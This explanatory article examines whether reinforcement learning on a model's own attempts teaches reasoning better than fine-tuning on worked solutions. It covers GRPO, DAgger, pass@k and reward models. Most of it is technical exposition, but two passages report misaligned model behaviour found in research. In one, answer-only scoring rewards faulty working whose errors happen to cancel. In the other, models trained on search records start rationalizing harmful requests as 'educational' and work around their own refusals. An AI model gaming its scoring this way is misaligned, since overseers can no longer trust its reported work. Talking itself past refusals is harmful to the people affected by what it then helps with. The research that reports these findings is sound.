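# Can feedback on exploratory attempts train AI systems to reason rather than imitate?

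## What would it mean for an AI system to reason rather than imitate?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which developers now train to solve mathematics problems, write programs and work through puzzles. Broadly, developers can either give a model correct solutions to copy or let it try problems itself and give it feedback on each attempt. The hope behind the second method is that a model will learn to reason if it has to find its own way to an answer, whereas a model that copies solutions would only reproduce what reasoning looks like. Whether that hope is justified depends partly on what "reason" and "imitate" mean for a model first trained only to continue other people's text.

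### How a language model learns

The small pieces of text, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words, or symbols. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces an answer to an exam question, and because the draws are random, the same question can get a different answer each time. One complete answer with its working is an *attempt*, or *rollout*.

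The probabilities come from *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss.

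*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same loss to a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as problems paired with worked solutions. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give an objective equivalent to

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T\big], \qquad \ell_t = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

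Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is its worked solution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. The solution has $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $\ell_t$ is the loss on it. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns is $\pi_\theta$. Minimising the loss means raising the probability of each token of the solution, given the problem and the correct solution up to that point.

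If a worked solution to $3(x + 4) - 5 = 22$ begins "Add 5 to both sides", the loss depends only on how probable the model made those words. The loss is the same whether the model gave the remaining probability to multiplying out the bracket, which is an equally good start, or to a mistake. Yu and colleagues claim that long worked solutions still push a model to learn real problem-solving mechanics instead of surface correlations. The loss doesn't guarantee this, and their own survey lists severe overfitting and limited generalization among the known weaknesses of standard SFT.

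Conditions in SFT also differ from those in use, because in training every prediction follows a correct beginning, whereas in use it follows whatever the model has just written, mistakes included. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes an early demonstration from around 2009, when Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to copy his driving in a racing video game. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so his recordings held few examples of getting back to it, and the network soon drifted off the track. It did far better once Ross let it drive and recorded how he would have steered from the positions it reached. The improved network was still imitating Ross, but its training data now covered its own mistakes.

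*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does away with the text to copy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the cycle as sampling several answers to many questions, shifting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating, often for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems. The quantity to maximise is the expected score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

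The important change, under the expectation sign, is that the solution $y$ comes from the model instead of a dataset. This makes the training *on-policy*, whereas SFT on somebody else's solutions is *off-policy*. The score, or reward, $r(x,y)$ is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum the primes below 20. A short program called a *verifier* extracts the last number from the attempt and compares it with 77, so the working above that number doesn't affect the score.

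RL methods differ in how they use scores to change the model. GRPO, for example, compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. But the methods share a limitation, because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails, as Understanding AI points out.

### Four kinds of help

A bare score and a full solution are the two extremes, and much recent work concerns what lies between them. Suppose the model attempts the equation above and writes "$3x + 4 - 5 = 22$, so $3x = 23$ and $x = 23/3$". Four kinds of help could enter its training, listed here from the least informative to the most:

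| Help | When it arrives | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Score | After the attempt | 0 |
| Critique | After the attempt | "The first line multiplies $x$ by 3 but leaves the 4 alone. The 3 applies to the whole bracket." |
| Hint | Before the attempt | "Start by adding 5 to both sides, which gives $3(x+4) = 27$." |
| Worked solution | In place of an attempt | "Add 5 to both sides: $3(x+4) = 27$. Divide by 3: $x + 4 = 9$. Subtract 4: $x = 5$." |

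A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show where the errors are or how many there are. A critique locates the error but leaves the model to fix it. A hint gives away part of the solution before the attempt, even if the model would have got that part right without it. A critique usually gives away less than a hint, but one that ends with the corrected line gives away more than a hint such as "deal with the bracket last". A verifier can supply the score for an equation, but a critique has to come from a person or another model. A *reward model*, a model trained to judge attempts, can supply either a score or a critique.

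The model receives none of the four at test time. The prompt contains only the equation, and the examiners compute a score but don't show it to the model. Hints, critiques and worked solutions are therefore *privileged information*, which is available only during training. The risk is that a model gets better at using help without getting better at the problem. After training on thousands of hinted equations, it may finish very reliably from $3(x+4) = 27$ but never learn to produce that line.

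### Copying a procedure and using it

Imitating a procedure can be part of reasoning. For example, a pupil can copy a routine for solving equations from the board (undo what is outside the bracket, divide, undo what is inside) and then reason with it to solve equations the teacher never wrote down. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend the same position for language models. They argue that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the results and revises them is doing a form of reasoning, even though it has no understanding in the philosophically demanding sense. They expect this reasoning to be brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense.

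There is a mathematical reason why copying can be enough. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) place pattern recognition and reasoning on one spectrum, according to how much of the preceding text the next token depends on. If it depends only on the last few tokens, a task contains relatively few distinct steps, but those steps can form an enormous number of chains. A model that has learned every step from examples can then combine them into chains it has never seen. The researchers trained transformers, the standard network design for language models, on artificial sequences with this property. Some of the models learned more than 95% of the possible sequences from a training set containing about one in a hundred billion, and models trained on short sequences also handled much longer ones.

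Artificial sequences are a favorable case, so the team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve equations much like the one above. Some versions were trained to imitate solutions that restated the current equation at regular intervals, from every operation to every seventh. Another was trained on solutions that listed only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides, divide both sides by −4"). The versions that restated the equation frequently were more accurate, and their correct answers more often came with correct steps. The version that left out the equation was no more accurate than one trained to answer without any working. Both kinds of solution read like reasoning, but only restating the equation seems to have helped the model reach the answer.

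Restating the equation also made the model more vulnerable to errors. When the researchers replaced operations at random during solving, each with a 20% chance, the version that restated the equation every time got 333 answers correct, while the version that never restated it got 473. This is probably because a model whose answer actually depends on its written steps is also affected by errors in them.

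Other authors think the word "reasoning" does not apply to language models at all. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities in a learned mapping from contexts to next tokens, with no explicit logical mechanism and hence no guarantee of consistency. Because this objection concerns mechanism, it seems that no exam result could settle it. Two other critical papers set criteria that experiments can at least partly test. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) describes written step-by-step working as constrained imitation, and its requirements for true reasoning include solving problems that differ from those in training in structure, not just in wording. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) requires a system to apply earlier learning to an unseen problem, and judges that language models fall short of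 this. Because that judgment concerns performance, training could in principle change it.

### Criteria for a gain in reasoning

For judging a training method, then, it helps to leave the word aside and ask what the trained model can do. Four working criteria cover most of what matters:

1. The gain appears unaided, when the model receives only the problem.
2. It transfers to changed or new problems.
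3. The steps leading to the answer are sound.
4. It exceeds what matched training without the feedback gives.

The unaided condition addresses the risk with hints. The transfer condition is needed because a model can reach a right answer through something much weaker than reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization, the near-exact reproduction of training text, from "comprehension", learned associations that still hold when the wording changes. It reserves "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what came before. The same question can require reasoning from one model but not from another. The paper suggests that a model that has seen three school-style word problems may still need to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to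 complete a familiar pattern.

Transfer comes in degrees. The mildest test changes only the surface of a problem, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats resilience to such changes as critical to robust reasoning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which models that could often plan how to stack coloured blocks did drastically worse when nonsense words replaced the names of the blocks and actions, even though the logic of the puzzle was the same. Problems with a new structure are harder still, since no renaming would turn them into problems from the training data.

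Requiring sound steps guards against lucky answers. Here is a bad solution to the same equation: "$22 - 5 = 17$, and $17 - 3 \times 4 = 5$, so $x = 5$." It subtracts the 5 instead of adding it and never divides by 3, but the errors cancel, so a verifier that reads only the final answer awards a 1. RL would make this working more likely. If the 22 is changed to 25, the same method gives 8 instead of the correct 6. A transfer test would therefore often expose the fault too, but reading the steps shows what the fault is. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check both whether the written steps are valid and whether they are faithful, which roughly means that the answer came from them. The equation-solving models above show why validity and faithfulness are separate questions.

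Matched training is the easiest criterion to forget. Almost any further practice on mathematics problems may improve a model's mathematics. Suppose a model rises from 40% to 55% on a test after training with critiques. If the same starting model reaches 53% with the same problems, the same amount of computation and only scores as feedback, the critiques account for two of the 15 points gained. What counts as a match depends on the claim, because a method that uses critiques also has to generate and process extra text, and a fair comparison uses the same amount of computation for something else.

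All four criteria concern a model's performance, not consciousness or any sense of understanding beyond what the model can do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based philosophical accounts that go further, treating satisfactory behaviour and success on benchmarks as enough for a machine to possess understanding. Readers who disagree about such accounts can still agree on whether a given model has met the criteria.

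### Success over many attempts

Since attempts vary at random, a model's success on a problem is a probability and not a yes or no. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.01$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all $k = 100$ attempts fail with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Its pass@100, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore about 63%.

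The pass@k measure became well known through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 handwritten problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure depends on having a way to recognise the correct program, in this case unit tests. For a further-trained version, Codex-S, a hundred attempts contained a correct program for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability solved only 44.5%. Researchers disagree over what a high pass@k reveals about a model's abilities. Pass@1 is the relevant number for describing what a user gets from a single question.

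In practice $p$ is unknown, so Chen and colleagues generate $n$ attempts per problem (they used 200), count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those attempts includes at least one correct one. They then average over problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the calculation assumes independent attempts from the same prompt, so it does not cover a second attempt written after a critique of the first.

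Averaging pass@1 across a benchmark can also mislead. A model that averages 1% may have a 1% chance of solving each problem, in which case its pass@100 is about 63%. Or it may always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others, in which case its pass@100 is still 1%.

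## What does a model learn by copying worked solutions?

Copying clean worked solutions gives a model no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The driving network that drifted off the track had the same problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how severe this problem can become and presents a way to fix it.

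### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. If errors had no consequences, the learner would make about $T\varepsilon$ of them. But an error can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where the training data offer no guidance. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. A first error at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, and adding up over all the steps at which it could happen gives roughly

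$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The expected number of errors can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, $T$. Ross and colleagues give the result as $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$ and credit it to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Here $\pi$ is the learner, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $J$ is the expected total cost of the task, with each step costing at most 1.

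They also cite an example that resembles language modelling, in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. If it gets 1% of items wrong under those conditions, their formula gives about 29 errors in a sequence of 100 items and about 76 in one of 200 when it has to use its own predictions instead.

Their remedy, called *DAgger* (for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

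1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and a program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the right action.
4. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

For this procedure, the bound becomes $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any one learner could achieve on the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and errors grow only in proportion to $T$. If a wrong action is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and errors can again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*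 (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert at any time.

One of the experiments used the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario pressed up against one. The copying learner often got stuck in that position, and more recordings of the planner didn't help. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but then received labels for that position and learned to get out of it. In a handwriting task, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous guess was a small part of the input in that task, whereas a language model's input includes everything it has written so far.

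Applying DAgger directly to worked solutions would require an expert to continue thousands of half-finished and partly wrong attempts. Like DAgger, RL trains the model on situations it reaches by itself, but it provides a score instead of the right next step. Training on these situations gives some reason to expect RL to hold up better than copying when conditions change.

### Changing the rules after training

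Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title became the debate's slogan. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, some initial SFT, then trained it further with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation.

One task was a card game called GeneralPoints, in which the model combines four card values into a formula that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. In the other task, V-IRL, the model had to follow directions through real streets. It chose among compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

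| Task under the changed rule | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, cards as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, surroundings as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, surroundings as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The GeneralPoints figures are the share of hands solved, while the V-IRL figures are the share of individual moves that were correct. RL also helped and SFT also hurt when the appearance of the task changed. When models trained only on black suits, RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When they trained on routes in New York, RL raised performance on 18 routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

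SFT reduced performance much more than RL improved it in most of the rule changes. A model that solves 15% of hands has not mastered the card game, and this one could try each hand up to five times and was notified by a verifier after each wrong formula. With only one try, RL improved success under the new rule by about half a percentage point, compared with six points with ten tries. RL therefore probably taught the model, in part, how to use the verifier's messages.

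RL also depended on the copying that came before it. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on GeneralPoints failed because the model's rambling replies contained nothing the verifier could score. RL failed to restore the performance of a model that had already had far too much SFT.

Chu and colleagues attribute the memorization to SFT itself rather than the data. They repeated the text version of the card game with SFT examples that included errors and verifier messages, and performance under the new rule still fell. But all their examples stated the same rule, and the solutions gave the formula without showing how to find it. Later studies changed both of these features.

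### Instructions that never varied

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides GeneralPoints, it used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models were trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested on other symbols, such as 1 to 4, with their meanings given in the prompt. After ordinary SFT, both models scored zero.

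To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" test, which asked for the new symbols but accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93% on it, close to its 98% on the original puzzle. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that was the same in every training example. This is reasonable given such data, since the loss doesn't reward attention to text that never changes.

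The researchers then replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt. Qwen's scores with unseen symbols rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and its score on the fake test dropped to zero. Llama's results were much the same.

Varying the instructions did not, however, make the models better at harder puzzles, as Qwen's results show:

| Training method | Sokoban, commands as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | GeneralPoints, face cards as 11–13 | GeneralPoints, five cards |
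|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT on written working | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT on written working, varied instructions | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

The third column gives results for the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Varied instructions alone barely changed these results, even though they worked well when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. Unlike 5 and 7, the numbers 11, 12 and 13 never appeared as card values in training, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the rule. Solutions that showed their working, often called *chains of thought*, helped with the arithmetic.

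The comparison with RL deserves less weight because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. Their RL run with Llama was also a weak baseline, reaching only 43% even on the original Sokoban puzzles. On five-card hands, Llama did better with RL (37%) than with any version of SFT (at most 23%).

### What the solutions contain

A worked solution can be a tidy derivation or a record of the search for one. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, compared them as training data. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve about 20,000 mathematics problems at length, with false starts and checks, followed by a clean step-by-step summary. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer. One group of models trained on the whole text, a second on the summaries alone, and a third on human solutions to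 the same problems, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. A fourth trained on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, which contains hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic.

These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, on tests of competition mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and following instructions (IFEval):

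| Training texts | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Full search and summary | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Summary only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, full search | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The summaries are correct, textbook-style worked solutions, yet copying them did little for competition mathematics. Copying the search that led to them more than quadrupled the score. Even search records from a number game helped far more on AIME than clean solutions to real mathematics problems, which is hard to explain if the model was only memorizing content. Ren and colleagues conclude that the transfer comes from procedures such as backtracking and checking.

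This fits the older work on compounding errors. A record of a search contains wrong turns followed by recoveries, so it shows the model what to do after a mistake. A clean solution, like a recording of a driver who never leaves the middle of the road, contains no examples of recovery. But the search records are also much longer, which gives the model more tokens to learn from and teaches it to write more before answering. Some of the gain may come from this extra length.

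The human solutions' poor results may partly explain why earlier studies that used such data concluded that SFT generalizes badly. The results also agree with a finding from POPE, a hint-based method covered later, that SFT on human solutions harmed subsequent RL. Human solutions can be good mathematics and still be poor training data for a small language model, because humans write for readers who can fill in the missing steps, and the model may not be able to.

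### Training length and model strength

After one pass through the 20,000 problems, the 14B model had improved in mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had become worse at following instructions. Results like this are the usual evidence against SFT. Ren and colleagues trained for eight passes, and several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level. The model's answers lengthened sharply as these scores fell and shortened as they recovered. The model seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to make use of the length.

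Repeating problems also helped more than adding new ones. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on AIME, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. Overfitting appeared mainly with 16 passes and a learning rate (the size of each update) that stayed high throughout.

Copying worked solutions didn't help models that were too weak. With the same data and schedule, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 improved less than the 14B version, and the 1.7B version gained almost nothing or became worse. It kept producing very long answers without the accuracy to match, imitating only the form of the solutions. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model gains. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of the Qwen3 models compared but reasoned less well before training. Training on Countdown raised its score on a set of 500 math problems only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while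 Qwen3-14B's rose from 77.8% to 91.5%. A model may need enough knowledge from pretraining to use the procedures it copies.

### Whose solutions, and how many

SFT and RL also differ in how much text they learn from, which makes many comparisons between them uneven. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that their RL run used eight attempts per problem, while SFT usually gets one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other tasks, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but fell behind on the other tasks, whether the solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained version of the same 7B model.

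Training on solutions from the RL-trained 7B model gave better results outside mathematics than training on solutions from the stronger model, and a mixture with 70% from the 7B model did better still. The analysis of compounding errors predicts this result too, since text from a model closely related to the student contains situations that the student is more likely to reach.

Some of the gap may reflect answer formatting more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model that copied Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because the scoring program could not find answers in the expected format. If so, RL's 45.7% on the same test partly reflects better formatting. This test alone noticeably affects the average.

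Hou and colleagues next gave SFT as many solutions as RL had used. With about 39,000 correct attempts, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers made it match RL, and a version with 90% of the texts from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. Wrong solutions may help because an attempt can contain many sound steps before the mistake that makes its answer wrong. Together with the poor results from terse human solutions, this suggests that a correct final answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a text to be worth copying.

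More solutions per problem also mean more ways of solving it. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each attempt and found 138 methods, most of them rare. The larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often and with more success on tests outside mathematics. Because dataset size and the range of methods grew together, the experiment can't show that the wider range caused these differences.

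Their mathematical model makes the idea more precise for a very small transformer and questions that each have $K$ valid methods, one of which dominates the SFT data. Each test question can be solved by only one method. SFT succeeds if that method made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions for the question, but gives the correct answer at most half the time if the share was $1/K$ or less. RL succeeds in either case, because every valid method earns the same score and the model learns them all about equally. The proof assumes that RL maximizes the exact expected score, but in practice RL samples its attempts, so it can miss a rare method altogether.

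*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes SFT's weaker generalization to its training data, and tries to close the gap for models that process images by filtering the SFT examples. Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO using the same 14B model, problems and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. However, total computation differed, and the SFT model learned from a 32B teacher, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts.

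### Where copying falls short

Copying can produce gains that appear unaided and carry over to new rules, harder puzzles and other subjects, provided that the model is capable enough and the solutions show how somebody found the answer. The slogan that SFT memorizes is therefore too strong. But copying depends on solutions that have already been found. Lin and colleagues took their written working from a model that had already had RL on the same two tasks. Most of the texts in Hou and colleagues' best mixtures came from an RL-trained model, and Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their teacher with DeepSeek-R1, which is known for its RL training. These experiments show that a student can copy much of what another model learned through RL, but they don't show that RL was unnecessary.

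The copied steps may also be unsound. Lin et al. and Ren et al. filtered solutions by their final answers, so a solution whose errors cancelled out would have passed. A student that copies it learns the faulty method along with the sound ones.

A model may also apply a copied procedure where it is unwanted. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on the full search records made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the summaries had a smaller effect. Models rationalized helping, for example by deciding that the request was "for educational purposes", in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on summaries and 67.3% after training on full searches. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them.

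## How does scoring a model's own attempts change it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model's parameters in nearly the same way as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy worked solutions. SFT gives every token in a worked solution the same weight. RL instead weights the tokens in the model's own attempts based on the scores, and a negative weight makes a token less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, draws this comparison.

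### One update, step by step

Suppose that the problem is again $3(x + 4) - 5 = 22$. One GRPO update then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, here eight.
2. A verifier scores them. Two end with $x = 5$ and get a 1, while the other six get a 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score. This leaves +0.75 for the correct attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones.
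4. The program divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43. The results, +1.73 and −0.58, are the attempts' *advantages*.
5. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages.

For a group of $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage and a simplified version of the loss are

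$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the SFT loss on its $t$-th token.

The full version of GRPO has two limits on how much the model changes. The program often makes several updates with one batch of attempts, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. GRPO therefore stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set factor. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token that started at 0.50 is not pushed any higher once it passes 0.60. GRPO also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy.

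An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this prediction is especially hard when the reasoning is long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the prediction by comparing the scores of finished attempts.

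Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

Shao and colleagues tested some of these ingredients separately on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct attempts worked better when the attempts came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model. This gap appeared late in training, once the two models had diverged. GRPO did better than both, but its advantage is harder to interpret because it penalized bad attempts and used graded scores from a reward model, while the simpler methods used only whether an attempt was right or wrong.

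### When every score is the same

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every difference from it is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the version of the formula in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then all 0, and the model learns nothing from the scores.

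If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such an uninformative group is

$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance that every attempt in a group gets the same score, leaving the model nothing to learn from, is about 85% with groups of 16 and about 53% with groups of 64. The figures are the same if it solves the problem 99 times in a hundred. The model therefore learns mainly from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, and these change as it improves. A larger group is more likely to include a rare success but can't help with a problem that the model never solves, which is one motivation for adding hints.

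### One number for a whole attempt

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. Suppose "Add 5 to both sides" opens both correct attempts and one of the six wrong ones. Ignoring differences in length, its total weight is $2 \times 1.73 - 0.58 \approx 2.89$, so the opening becomes more likely even though it also appeared in a wrong attempt. Over many attempts, steps that tend to lead to correct answers gain probability without anyone labelling them as good.

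This works only on average. An attempt that reaches the right answer because its errors cancel out gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. Training makes the faulty method less likely only when the model also tries it on problems where it fails. In a wrong attempt with five sound steps and an error in the sixth, all six steps get −0.58, so the sound steps are penalized too.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model trained on final answers alone. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. It correctly answered 12, but wrote in its working that "there are 2 days in a day".

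### Three sources of scores

Scores can come from a verifier or from either of two kinds of reward model:

| Source | What it scores | Where its standard comes from | Treatment of a lucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The final answer, or a program's output on tests | A known answer or a set of tests | Full score |
| Outcome reward model | The whole attempt | Earlier attempts, marked by whether the final answer was correct | A low score only if the model has learned to recognise bad working |
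| Process reward model | Each step | Labels on individual steps, often from people | A low score from the first bad step, if the model detects it |

A verifier takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but it limits which problems can be used for training. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their RL data because proofs are difficult to verify. For programs, Lambert describes both all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit for the share of tests passed.

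Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison of outcome and process feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. To train the process reward model, they asked people to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 attempts. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The outcome reward model needed no human labels because a program could compare the final answers with the known ones.

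Their RL method was simpler than GRPO. The model wrote 96 attempts per problem, trained on those with a correct final answer or a high score from a reward model, and repeated the cycle. At test time it again wrote 96 attempts, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one to submit. People then checked the working behind the correct answers.

| Training | Choice of attempt at test time | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty working |
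|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| RL on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then RL on outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
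| SFT, then RL on process model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Reinforcement learning on final answers came close to supervised fine-tuning in accuracy, with only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of a full solution. But its correct answers more often came from faulty reasoning. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The estimated share of correct answers with faulty reasoning under reinforcement learning was 19.8%, but it would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

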